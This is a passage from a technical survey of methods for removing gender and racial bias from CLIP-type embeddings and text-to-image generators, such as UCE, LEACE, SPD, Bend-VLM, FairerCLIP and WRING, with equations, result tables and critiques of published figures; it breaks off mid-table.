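Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does look at generated pictures. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, leave the text encoder alone and change the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to edit, such as "doctor", and $P$ the set to preserve. With $W^{\text{old}}$ for the original matrix and $v_i^*$ for the desired output for concept $c_i$, the new matrix minimises

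$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

provided that the concept vectors span the space, so that the inverse exists. To balance a profession over attributes with embeddings $a_1,\dots,a_p$ (such as "male" and "female"), the desired output is

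$$v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}\big(c_i+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_pa_p\big)$$

UCE differs from the calibration matrix mainly in using a separate target for each profession and an explicit list of concepts to leave unchanged. Where the edit happens matters less. If $C$ multiplies every token's vector, then $W(Cc)=(WC)c$, so editing the text vectors has the same effect as replacing $W_k$ with $W_kC$ and $W_v$ with $W_vC$.

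UCE finds the weights $\alpha$ by trial and error:

1. Generate images for each profession and let CLIP estimate the share of each attribute.
2. Adjust the weights of every profession that is still uneven, then recompute $W_k$ and $W_v$.
3. Once a profession's shares are within five percentage points of the target, move it to the preserved set.
4. Repeat until no professions are left to edit.

(As printed, the update in step 2 strengthens whichever attribute is already too common, unless the step size is negative.)

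The next table gives the deviation from an even gender split as a fraction of one half, so 0 means an even split and 1 means everyone has the same gender. CLIP again labelled the images, 250 per profession. TIME is an earlier method that edits cross-attention and has no list of concepts to preserve.

| Profession | Unedited | Chuang and colleagues | TIME | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
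| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Average of 35 professions | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

On average, the more common gender makes up about 84% of the unedited images, 78% after the edit of Chuang and colleagues, and 61% with UCE. The first two figures are close to those Chuang and colleagues reported. Their edit does much better on the three professions that are among their 80 training jobs (librarians, teachers and doctors) than on the two that aren't (sheriffs and analysts). Five professions are too few to prove that inclusion in the training jobs explains this gap, but the pattern fits the evidence that the male–female difference varies between jobs.

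UCE's lead is harder to interpret, because CLIP provides both the feedback during the edit and the final score. An edit that benefited from CLIP's mistakes would score better than it should, and Gandikota and colleagues have no human labels to rule this out. The final result also misses the stopping rule, which requires a share within five points of one half. That corresponds to a deviation of at most 0.10, but the average is 0.22. Tuning may have used too few images, or later edits may have disturbed earlier ones.

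For race, Gandikota and colleagues show sample pictures but give no score, because they consider automatic race labels too unreliable. The large disagreement between CLIP and the human annotators on race supports this caution.

They also found that gender associations can come from words that nobody would think to list. Men appeared in 50% of 100 pictures of "a person", but in 88% of pictures of "a successful person". Balancing "doctor" doesn't correct the gender association that "successful" adds to a prompt.

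### When the prompt states a gender

None of these counts shows whether the generator still follows a request for a man or a woman. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this, along with a new method, on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The new method removes differences between prompts instead of whole prompts. GPT-5 writes several versions of the neutral prompt for each gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor", and the rescaled average of their embeddings represents that gender. The gender direction is the difference between the two averages.

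The method then removes only part of the component along that direction. Let $s$ be the length of the embedding's gender component and $t$ the length of the rest, with $s^2+t^2=1$. The edited embedding also has length 1, and the length of its gender component is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathcal E-t\sqrt{\mathcal E^2-s^2}}{\mathcal E^2+t^2},\qquad \mathcal E=s+\frac{1-t}{s}$$

This is the point where the fraction of the gender component that remains equals the loss of similarity to the original embedding divided by the loss under full projection. For $s=0.6$ and $t=0.8$, $\alpha^*$ is 0.24, which keeps 40% of the gender component. For small $s$, the fraction kept approaches 38%, so the formula gives nearly the same compromise for most prompts.

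In the results below, BLIP-2 classified the gender of people in images of 34 occupations, and three human annotators did the same for the five occupations with the most uneven gender split before any edit. The CLIP score measures how well images match prompts that state a gender. The last column gives the share of images that people judged to show the stated gender, for the five of these prompts with the lowest CLIP scores under the unedited model. SFID replaces the coordinates most predictive of gender with neutral values.

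| Edit | Discrepancy, 34 occupations | Discrepancy, five occupations | CLIP score | Correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.586 | 32.8 | 75.4% |
| Projection | 0.396 | 0.284 | 19.7 | 53.4% |
| Calibration | 0.415 | 0.292 | 20.7 | 56.6% |
| SFID | 0.411 | 0.294 | 22.6 | 67.2% |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.397 | 0.288 | 24.2 | 74.6% |

All four edits balance neutral prompts about equally well, but they differ greatly on prompts that state a gender. Projection and calibration score little better than the 50% that a generator would get by ignoring the stated gender and drawing men and women equally often. Calibration uses a matrix meant to make "male doctor" and "female doctor" nearly identical, so it also removes the difference when the user wants it. If the calibration tested here included the projection that Chuang and colleagues had dropped for image generation, that may explain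 part of its low score.

Lian and colleagues' edited model shows the gender stated in the prompt almost as reliably as the unedited model, but its CLIP score is 26% lower, so something else in the pictures matches the prompts less well. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits how far an embedding moves, which they acknowledge doesn't guarantee performance on a task. The human labels may also be biased towards edits that blur gender, because the team regenerated any image that the annotators disagreed on or couldn't classify.

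In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) also test subspace projection on image generation. This method uses labelled embeddings instead of prompts to find the directions to remove. They report an average improvement of 18.5% over the best earlier method, but that average is across four fairness measures and isn't specific to generated images.

The calibration results from Chuang et al. and Lian et al. both come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP-type text encoder. These results don't establish whether the same edit would work in a generator such as Google's Imagen, which encodes prompts with T5, a model trained only on text. The calibration formula needs only text embeddings, so it could be applied to T5 without a shared embedding space. But T5 may represent gender differently, and its output is also a sequence of token vectors, so one would still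 have to decide how to apply the matrix to them.

### Balancing groups without naming them

SelfDebias, a method by Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, doesn't need a name for the attribute. Its purpose is to handle prompts such as a peaceful scene, for which a user may not know what is over-represented. It leaves the prompt and the generator's weights unchanged and edits the activations in the narrowest layer of the denoising network:

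1. Generate 2,000 images for the prompt and record these activations.
2. Embed the images with CLIP, and train a small network to map the activations to the image embeddings.
3. Group the mapped activations into clusters, and split large clusters further.
4. While generating a new batch, estimate how its images are spread over the clusters, and adjust the activations to bring that spread closer to a target.

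The mapping in step 2 is necessary because the raw activations mix many features. When Korada and colleagues split the activations for "A face of a person" into two clusters, the clusters didn't match the genders that CLIP assigned. The groups that SelfDebias balances therefore depend on what CLIP's image embeddings separate, which might be men and women but could also be camera angles or backgrounds.

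The target split between the main groups can be uneven because it depends on how many smaller clusters each group is divided into. A cluster from the first round has weight 1, and one from the next round has weight 1/2. Suppose the first round separates men from women, and the next splits the men into three clusters but leaves the women together. The women then have weight 1 and the men 3 × 1/2 = 3/2, so the target is 60% men.

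Korada and colleagues report that SelfDebias reduces demographic bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 while maintaining image quality. They measure the bias with the same discrepancy formula, using a classifier trained for each attribute, so the evaluation requires naming the attribute even though the method doesn't.

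## What can still be read from an embedding after a direction is removed

A classifier's predictions can be unaffected by the background of a photograph even though the photograph's embedding still contains information about it. Residual leakage is the information about a removed attribute that remains recoverable from the edited embedding. Researchers measure it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the embedding alone.

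Word vectors had this problem too. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. They concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias. This can happen because the neutralising step of Bolukbasi and colleagues makes "nurse" perpendicular to the gender direction but doesn't change other directions, in which "nurse" may still resemble words that texts associate with women.

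### When no linear probe can succeed

*LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear classifier can predict an attribute from an embedding better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group has the same mean embedding.

If all groups have the same mean embedding, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower average convex loss than a constant guess. A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's mean, and by Jensen's inequality, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that score. When the means are equal, this score is the same for every group, so always guessing it does at least as well as the classifier.

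For the converse, take logistic regression with two groups whose means are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, and let $p$ be the share of images in the first group. At the best constant guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $p(1-p)(\mu_0-\mu_1)$. If the means differ, moving the weights a small step along $\mu_1-\mu_0$ gives a linear classifier with lower loss than the constant guess.

This gives a simple formula for how much a text-defined direction leaves behind. Let $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ be the difference between the mean image embeddings, $v$ a text-defined direction of length 1, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Projecting out $v$ changes the difference to

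$$\delta'=\delta-(v\cdot\delta)\,v,\qquad \lVert\delta'\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2-(v\cdot\delta)^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

so $\lVert\delta'\rVert=\lVert\delta\rVert\sin\theta$. With a cosine of 0.5, 87% of the separation remains. Even a cosine of 0.9 leaves 44%, and 0.99 leaves 14%. If the edit removes several directions, $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and their span.

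The effect on a probe depends on how widely the embeddings spread around their means. Suppose the groups are equally large and normally distributed, with the same spread in every direction, and a probe starts at 94.7% accuracy. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.5 lowers its accuracy only to about 92%, while removing one with a cosine of 0.9 lowers it to about 76%.

In the toy space from the first section, photographs with water and land backgrounds differ by (0, 1.6, 0). The tilted direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with this difference. Projecting out the tilted direction leaves a difference of (−0.77, 0.58, 0), which is 60% as long as the original. This remainder points partly along the bird axis, so a water background now makes any bird look more like a landbird. This is why the edit caused errors on waterbirds in front of water.

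### What equal means leave behind

Someone with labelled images can remove $\delta$ itself. LEACE does this while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. For an attribute with two values, and embeddings with overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

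The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the images used for fitting. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both limits in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using CelebA and four image encoders, including CLIP's, whose output they took just before its projection into the shared space. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the fitting images, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5. On new faces, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, but small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Two groups can have the same mean but different distributions. If one group is more spread out, for example, an image's distance from the shared mean helps predict its group.

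A direction computed from labels can also be tilted away from the background axis. Suppose that, in the toy space, both kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of each appear on their usual background. The average photograph with water is then shifted towards "waterbird", and the difference between the two backgrounds' means is (0.58, 1.6, 0), about 20 degrees from the background axis. Projecting out this direction makes the two overall means equal, but 34% of the background separation remains within each kind of bird.

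He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the class and the attribute are associated. No edit can then equalise the attribute's means both overall and within each class while preserving a linear signal for the class. Their practical example uses chest X-rays, where the class is a collapsed lung and the attribute is a chest tube, which most often appears in patients with a collapsed lung. The encoder is RAD-DINO, which was trained on X-rays alone.

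| Edit | Linear AUROC for the diagnosis | AUROC for the tube, given the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.767 |

Equalising the means within each diagnosis hides the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE and preserves much more information about the diagnosis. However, every image used for fitting needs both a tube label and a diagnosis label.

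### Replacing single coordinates

SFID, the coordinate-replacement method from the previous section, trains a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict the attribute. It then replaces the 100 coordinates that contribute most to the forest's predictions with their averages over images that the forest classifies with low confidence. Zhao and colleagues criticise SFID on three grounds, using 512-dimensional embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/32.

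Attributes share coordinates. On FairFace, 37 of the top 100 coordinates for gender are also among the top 100 for race, and 31 are among the top 100 for age, so removing gender also damages information about race and age. Zhao and colleagues call the entanglement severe, but race and age share 20 coordinates, about what two random sets of 100 would share on average (19.5). Even that overlap contradicts the assumption that each attribute has its own coordinates.

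The selected coordinates also vary between datasets. Of the 100 gender coordinates selected on FairFace, 40 are among the top 100 on FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled by occupation, gender and other attributes. That is twice the overlap expected by chance, but an edit fitted on FairFace would miss 60 of FACET's 100 most informative coordinates.

The most serious criticism of SFID is that it removes very little gender information. A linear probe for gender scored 94.7% before the edit and 94.0% after it, even though SFID had replaced almost a fifth of the coordinates. The remaining coordinates must contain nearly the same information about gender.

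### Removing one probe after another

Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), the alternative from Zhao and colleagues, removes directions that need not line up with any coordinate:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Project out the direction of its weights. (An attribute with more than two values can give several directions.)
3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings, and continue until $r$ directions are gone.
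4. Average the embeddings of images on which a random forest is least confident, and add the part of this neutral mean that lies in the removed span.

If the rows of $U$ are the removed directions, perpendicular and of length 1, and $\bar x$ is the neutral mean, the result is

$$\hat x=x-U^\top Ux+U^\top U\bar x$$

The last term is the same for every image, so it can't restore a difference between groups. In a test with 52 occupations, it raised classification accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

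The table gives the accuracy of new linear probes on FairFace, in per cent. The edits in each row target that row's attribute.

| Attribute | No edit | SFID | SPD, $r=1$ | SPD, $r=5$ | SPD, $r=10$ | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 14.3 |
| Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 11.1 |

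Removing five directions erases far more information than SFID does, though gender remains partly readable even after ten are removed. The age results may be better than they look, because if the nine age groups differ in size, a probe that always guesses the most common group will score above 11.1%.

Zhao and colleagues infer from the results for $r=1$ that the information is spread over several directions, but this doesn't follow for gender. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that removing one direction defeats every linear probe on the fitting data if that direction is $\delta$, the difference between the two groups' means. SPD instead removes the direction of the probe's weights, which can differ from $\delta$. Suppose $\delta=(1,1)$, and the variance within each group is 0.1 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best linear classifier gives the less noisy coordinate ten times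 the weight, so its direction is (10, 1). This has a cosine of 0.77 with $\delta$, and removing it leaves 63% of the mean difference, which another linear probe can use.

The effect of a larger $r$ on other attributes depends on which attribute is removed. Removing ten gender directions changes race and age probe accuracy by less than a point. But removing ten age directions lowers gender accuracy to 55.5%, which is lower than after removing ten gender directions. Most of that drop comes from the last five age directions, which lower age accuracy by only 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues used $r=5$ for their other tests.

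### Unreadable and unused

A particular classifier may not use an attribute that a probe can read from the embedding. With class prompts $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, a two-class classifier has the same average score for both attribute groups if $(\beta_1-\beta_0)\cdot\delta=0$. For every linear probe to fail, $w\cdot\delta$ must be zero for all weights $w$, which requires $\delta=0$. In the toy space, deleting the background coordinate from the class prompts makes the classifier ignore the background, but a probe can still read it perfectly from the photographs. Any edit that changes only the prompts, including the calibration of Chuang and colleagues, likewise leaves what a probe can read from the photographs unchanged.

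Whether an attribute must be unreadable depends on how the embeddings will be used. A hospital that shares embeddings can't control what classifiers others will train on them, so a private attribute has to be unreadable. If the classifier is fixed, it is enough that it doesn't use the attribute.

Zhao and colleagues' tests show how much the two can differ. The table gives results for unedited embeddings, then SFID, then SPD. Disparity compares two demographic groups over FACET's 52 occupations. Search skew compares the gender mix of the first 100 results for gender-neutral Flickr30k captions with the mix in the whole collection. X-VLM is another image-text model.

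| Model | Accuracy | Disparity | Search skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 51.9 / 50.9 / 51.4 | 11.08 / 9.63 / 9.55 | 0.188 / 0.141 / 0.118 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 52.2 / 52.1 / 51.3 | 11.60 / 10.15 / 9.94 | 0.172 / 0.074 / 0.070 |
| X-VLM | 55.7 / 53.7 / 54.3 | 11.72 / 9.91 / 9.85 | 0.236 / 0.203 / 0.186 |

SFID lowers disparity almost as much as SPD, although it hardly affects the probes. The two methods differ by at most 0.21, while the standard deviations are about 0.8. The probes and the occupation test used different photographs, but there is little sign here that making an attribute harder to read also makes classification fairer. (The published formula for disparity averages differences in prediction rates, which can't exceed 3.8 points with 52 classes. The figures probably measure differences in accuracy within each occupation.)

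The 18.5% average improvement across four fairness measures, mentioned in the previous section, is hard to reproduce from Zhao and colleagues' tables. Compared with SFID, SPD lowers disparity by about 1% on average and search skew by 10%. For generated images, it lowers errors by 3% on prompts that state a gender, and gender imbalance by 3% on neutral prompts. If these are the four measures, the average improvement is about 4% over SFID and about 25% over the unedited models.

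### A different direction for each query

A single gender direction may not suit every query. Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, argue that the difference between a male and a female nurse may not point the same way as the difference between a baby boy and a baby girl. Their method, Bend-VLM, edits each query separately:

1. A language model adds each attribute value to the query, producing "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse".
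2. Bend-VLM subtracts the original query's embedding from each of these, adds general prompts such as "a picture of a man", and projects all these directions out of the query.
3. From a reference set with gender labels, it selects the 100 images of men and the 100 of women most similar to the edited query.
4. It moves the query to the nearest point that is equally similar, on average, to both sets.

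With $d$ for the difference between the mean embeddings of the two image sets and $z'$ for the query after step 2, the formula for step 4 simplifies to

$$z^*\propto z'-\frac{z'\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

This is also an orthogonal projection, but its direction comes from a difference between images instead of sentences. Selecting images close to the query also keeps the comparison roughly within one class, much like equalising the means within each diagnosis.

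The next table covers searches for hair colour on CelebA. MaxSkew compares the gender mix of the first 500 results with that of the dataset, and AUROC measures how well the query identifies hair colour for the gender with the worse score.

| Edit | MaxSkew, ViT-B/16 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | MaxSkew, ViT-L/14 | AUROC, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.701 | 0.307 | 0.761 |
| Fixed projection | 0.252 | 0.775 | 0.295 | 0.807 |
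| Query-specific text only | 0.299 | 0.772 | 0.308 | 0.796 |
| Labelled images only | 0.256 | 0.700 | 0.204 | 0.754 |
| Bend-VLM, both steps | 0.191 | 0.772 | 0.132 | 0.802 |

With both models, query-specific text directions alone leave more skew than the fixed projection of Chuang and colleagues, so the results don't support the idea that a fixed direction is the main problem. The labelled images reduce the skew more than the text step does, and the text step improves recognition of hair colour.

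Bend-VLM's advantage is larger for queries with words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". On FairFace with ViT-B/16, the gender MaxSkew for these queries is 0.338 without an edit, 0.520 with fixed projection and 0.080 with Bend-VLM.

Bend-VLM's reference set needs attribute labels but no class labels, and it can come from another dataset. With FairFace as the reference for CelebA, ViT-L/14 reached a MaxSkew of 0.116 and an AUROC of 0.791. Because Bend-VLM edits only the query, gender remains fully readable from the image embeddings.

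### Measuring dependence with kernels

FairerCLIP, from Dehdashtian and colleagues, changes both kinds of embedding and aims to remove nonlinear dependence as well. It maps each original embedding to a new one, $Z$, with kernel functions, which are nonlinear functions built from similarities to training examples. It measures the dependence of $Z$ on the attribute $S$ as

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S)=\sum_j\sum_\beta \mathrm{Cov}\big(Z_j,\beta(S)\big)^2$$

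where $Z_j$ is a coordinate of $Z$ and the functions $\beta$ come from a kernel on the attribute. Training lowers this quantity for images and text, raises their dependence on the class, and keeps the two kinds of embedding aligned. It alternates between the image mapping and the text mapping, and each step has a closed-form solution. On Waterbirds, training takes 32 seconds, compared with 1,202 for the contrastive adapter of Zhang and Ré.

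Dehdashtian and colleagues write that the measure accounts for all linear and nonlinear relations between $Z$ and $S$. This is too strong for an attribute with two values. Every function of a variable that is 0 or 1 has the form $\beta(S)=a+bS$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z_j,\beta(S)\big)=b\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_j,S)$$

and the measure is zero whenever the two groups have the same mean in the new space. That is the LEACE condition again. FairerCLIP can suppress nonlinear features of the original embedding, but a neural network could still find the attribute in the new one.

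FairerCLIP trains on images with or without labels. When there are no labels, it uses CLIP to predict each image's class and attribute from prompts. It updates the class predictions during training but keeps the original attribute predictions, because the edited embeddings contain less information about the attribute. Updating the class predictions raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 86.1% with ViT-L/14.

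These are worst-group accuracies without training labels:

| Benchmark and model | Unedited | Projection and calibration | FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 76.1 | 86.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 80.4 |

FairerCLIP has a clear lead with ViT-L/14 but not with ResNet-50, and a later section covers its results on images with two shortcuts.

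Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested recognition of high cheekbones, which they treat as inherently related to sex. They trained with true labels and measured the difference between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised high cheekbones. With ViT-L/14, FairerCLIP reduced this difference from a linear probe's 14 percentage points to 0.005, while average accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 83.8%. Sex may still be readable from the embeddings, because the test measured only the classifier's output.

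## How removing one bias changes others

Besides leaving traces of the attribute that the user meant to remove (residual leakage), an edit can change attributes that nobody considered. In MIT News' *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”*, Marzyeh Ghassemi gives the example of a search for pictures of clinical staff, where removing racial bias could increase gender bias. *WRING Out The Bias*, by Gerych and colleagues, including Ghassemi, attributes this side effect to orthogonal projection. Their alternative, WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), replaces the removed part of an embedding instead of deleting it.

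### The amplification equation

Let $v$ be the embedding of a query and $Pv$ the part of it that lies in the subspace to be removed, so that projection leaves $v-Pv$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be vectors of length 1 for two values of some other attribute, such as two racial groups. The query's bias towards $d_1$ is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$b(v)=\frac{v\cdot d_1-v\cdot d_2}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

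Putting $v-Pv$ in place of $v$ and separating the terms gives

$$b(v-Pv)=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert}\,b(v)+\frac{Pv\cdot(d_2-d_1)}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert}$$

The factor in front of $b(v)$ is greater than 1 whenever projection removes anything, because the remainder is shorter than the original. The second term depends on how much the removed part overlaps with the other attribute, and it is zero if the two are perpendicular.

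Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the removed part has length 0.6, so the remainder has length 0.8. If the removed part doesn't overlap with another bias of 0.08, that bias rises to 0.08/0.8, or 0.10. If the removed part contributed 0.03 of that bias, the bias falls to (0.08 − 0.03)/0.8, or 0.063. If it offset the bias by 0.03, the bias rises to (0.08 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.138.

The factor by which other biases grow depends heavily on how much the projection removes. Removing a part of length 0.25 increases them by only 3%. But the blond-hair prompt of Chuang and colleagues has a similarity of 0.85 with their female prompt, and projecting out the female prompt alone gives a factor of 1.9.

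Gerych and colleagues expect the overlap to be small in most cases, since random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. For gender and race, they report an average similarity of at most 0.026 between the directions. Even a similarity this small can matter. If the removed part in the example had a similarity of 0.026 with $d_2$ and none with $d_1$, the overlap term would be 0.6 × 0.026/0.8, or 0.0195, which is about the same as the 0.02 that amplification adds.

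### Why amplification doesn't reorder search results

A search engine that uses the edited query ranks each image $x$ by

$$\frac{v\cdot x-Pv\cdot x}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert}$$

The length of the query vector doesn't affect the ranking, so amplification alone would not change the racial mix of the first 1,000 results. The ranking changes only because projection subtracts $Pv\cdot x$ from each image's score, and this amount differs between images.

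Subtracting the gender direction can increase racial skew even if the gender and race directions are perpendicular. Suppose a collection is split equally among men and women from two racial groups, A and B. For one query, men score 0.06 higher than women, and group A scores 0.02 higher than group B. The top half of the results then contains only men, half of them from each group. The racial difference affects only the order within each gender. After gender is removed, that difference decides the whole ranking, and the top half comes entirely from group A.

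Amplification matters when an application uses the size of the similarities. A filter that accepts every image above a fixed threshold will accept a different set, and a softmax will turn larger differences into more confident probabilities. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* reports that rescaling CLIP embeddings after a projection changes the range of their cosine similarities, so a threshold chosen beforehand may no longer work.

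Each edited class prompt also has its own scaling factor, so rescaling the prompts can change a prediction. Suppose that, after projection, two class prompts have lengths of 0.8 and 0.95, and their dot products with a photograph are 0.20 and 0.22. Rescaling both prompts to length 1 gives similarities of 0.25 and 0.23, which changes the prediction from the second class to the first.

### Replacing what was removed

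Let the columns of $A$ be the vectors $c_1,\dots,c_m$ for the groups that the edit should treat equally, each of length 1. WRING computes

$$v_{\text{W}}=v-Pv+\lVert Pv\rVert\,w,\qquad w=\frac{\tilde w}{\lVert\tilde w\rVert},\qquad \tilde w=A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The replacement vector $w$ has two properties:

- It lies in the removed subspace, so the edited embedding has the same length as the original. Its similarity to anything perpendicular to that subspace doesn't change.
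- It is equally similar to every group, because $A^\top\tilde w=\mathbf 1$.

In the example above, WRING puts the removed length of 0.6 back along $w$. The total length stays at 1, and the bias stays at 0.08.

With two groups, $w$ points along $c_1+c_2$. In the toy space, the water prompt (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the land prompt (0, −0.6, 0.8) give $w=(0,0,1)$. Projecting both prompts out of the waterbird prompt (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) leaves (0.48, 0, 0), whereas WRING produces (0.48, 0, 0.88). Both edits remove the background, which is the second coordinate, but only WRING keeps the third coordinate, which all captions share.

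If the other attribute does overlap with the removed subspace, WRING can still change it:

$$b(v_{\text W})=b(v)+\frac{Pv\cdot(d_2-d_1)+\lVert Pv\rVert\,w\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Gerych and colleagues call the last term a dampening term, but its sign depends on whether $w$ is closer to $d_1$ or $d_2$, so it can also add to the change.

WRING doesn't help with the hidden racial bias in the search for groups A and B either. If every photograph is equally similar to $w$, the replacement adds the same amount to every score, and WRING produces the same ranking as projection. WRING can improve on projection in a search only if the photographs differ in how similar they are to $w$.

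Keeping the length constant isn't enough to prevent amplification. *IsoAct*, by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), changes an embedding's component along a direction $u$ from $p$ to a neutral value $p^+$, then stretches or shrinks the rest so that the total length stays at 1:

$$x^+=p^+u+\sqrt{\frac{1-(p^+)^2}{1-p^2}}\;(x-pu)$$

If $p=0.6$ and $p^+=0$, this multiplies everything else by 1.25, as projection followed by rescaling does. In a simulation on a three-dimensional sphere, IsoAct preserved a second attribute for every point, while three other methods preserved it for at most 30.5% of points. But Park and colleagues guarantee only that edited points stay on the sphere, and they note that distances between points can change.

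### Side effects in image search

Gerych and colleagues tested three CLIP models and repeated each experiment on 100 random resamples of the data. On FairFace and CelebA, they removed gender and measured the effect on race, or the reverse. On Spawrious, a set of dog pictures, they did the same with breed and background. The face queries were words such as "elegant", "intelligent" and "exotic", and the dog queries included "guarding" and "playing fetch".

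Imbalance here is the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. The plots show the absolute change in the other attribute's imbalance, so a fall from 10 points to 5 looks the same as a rise from 10 to 15. The appendix gives signed changes, which show whether the side effect is harmful. In the table, the first number is the targeted attribute's remaining imbalance in percentage points, and the second is the relative change for the other attribute.

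| Edit and source of directions | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 / 0 | 13.5 / 0 | 14.5 / 0 |
| Projection, text | 15.0 / −0.6% | 16.1 / −0.3% | 16.2 / +0.6% |
| WRING, text | 15.2 / −0.8% | 15.8 / +1.0% | 15.3 / +0.3% |
| Projection, images | 4.8 / +26.7% | 4.7 / +20.8% | 4.0 / +5.3% |
| WRING, images | 4.8 / +0.4% | 4.5 / −1.5% | 4.4 / +1.6% |

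Directions defined by text have almost no side effects, but they also fail to remove the targeted bias. With two of the three models, they make the imbalance worse, whether the edit is projection or WRING. A shortage of prompts doesn't explain the failure, since Gerych and colleagues wrote dozens for each gender and race and subtracted neutral prompts such as "A construction worker in a helmet". Directions from labelled photographs remove about two thirds or more of the imbalance.

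With image directions, projection and WRING reduce the targeted imbalance about equally, so their side effects can be compared directly. WRING's are much smaller on average, although projection's vary widely (the increase of 20.8% has a spread of 20.5). WRING also changes the other attribute less than projection does in 51 of 54 combinations of dataset, model, query type and attribute. The average absolute change is 1.9 percentage points with projection and 0.3 with WRING on FairFace, 7.5 and 0.7 on CelebA, and 3.7 and 1.5 on the dog pictures.

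The largest effects come from removing race on CelebA. For words about behaviour with ViT-L/14, projection reduces the racial imbalance from 6.2 points to 4.3 but changes the gender imbalance by 20.5 points. The gender imbalance started at only 17.7 points, so this must mostly be an increase. WRING changes the gender imbalance by 0.5 points. CelebA has no race labels, so CLIP itself classified the faces as white or Black.

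Gerych and colleagues also use a set of fashion photographs, where the directions for season, colour and gender overlap much more, with an average similarity of up to 0.23. They report only retrieval accuracy and sample pictures for this set, although under the equation its side effects are the hardest to predict.

### What the experiments say about the cause

This measure of imbalance depends only on the ranking, so the amplification factor can't explain the results. The image directions are a more likely cause. According to the appendix, each is the average embedding of a group's photographs, so the directions for men and women both include whatever all faces have in common. Projecting out both directions removes these shared features too. WRING restores them along $w$, so with two groups it may do little more than remove the difference $c_1-c_2$.

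The formula supports this reading. If Gerych and colleagues had subtracted the overall average first, the two groups' directions would be exact opposites, and no $w$ with the required properties would exist. They don't report results for projecting out only the difference between the two averages, a test that would show how much of WRING's advantage comes from keeping the common part.

An experiment in the earlier Bend-VLM paper points the same way. Gerych and colleagues removed gender from searches for hair colour on FairFace and measured racial skew. The published headings for the two measures appear to be swapped, since one set of values would otherwise exceed its mathematical maximum. With the headings corrected, the results are:

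| Edit for gender | MaxSkew for race |
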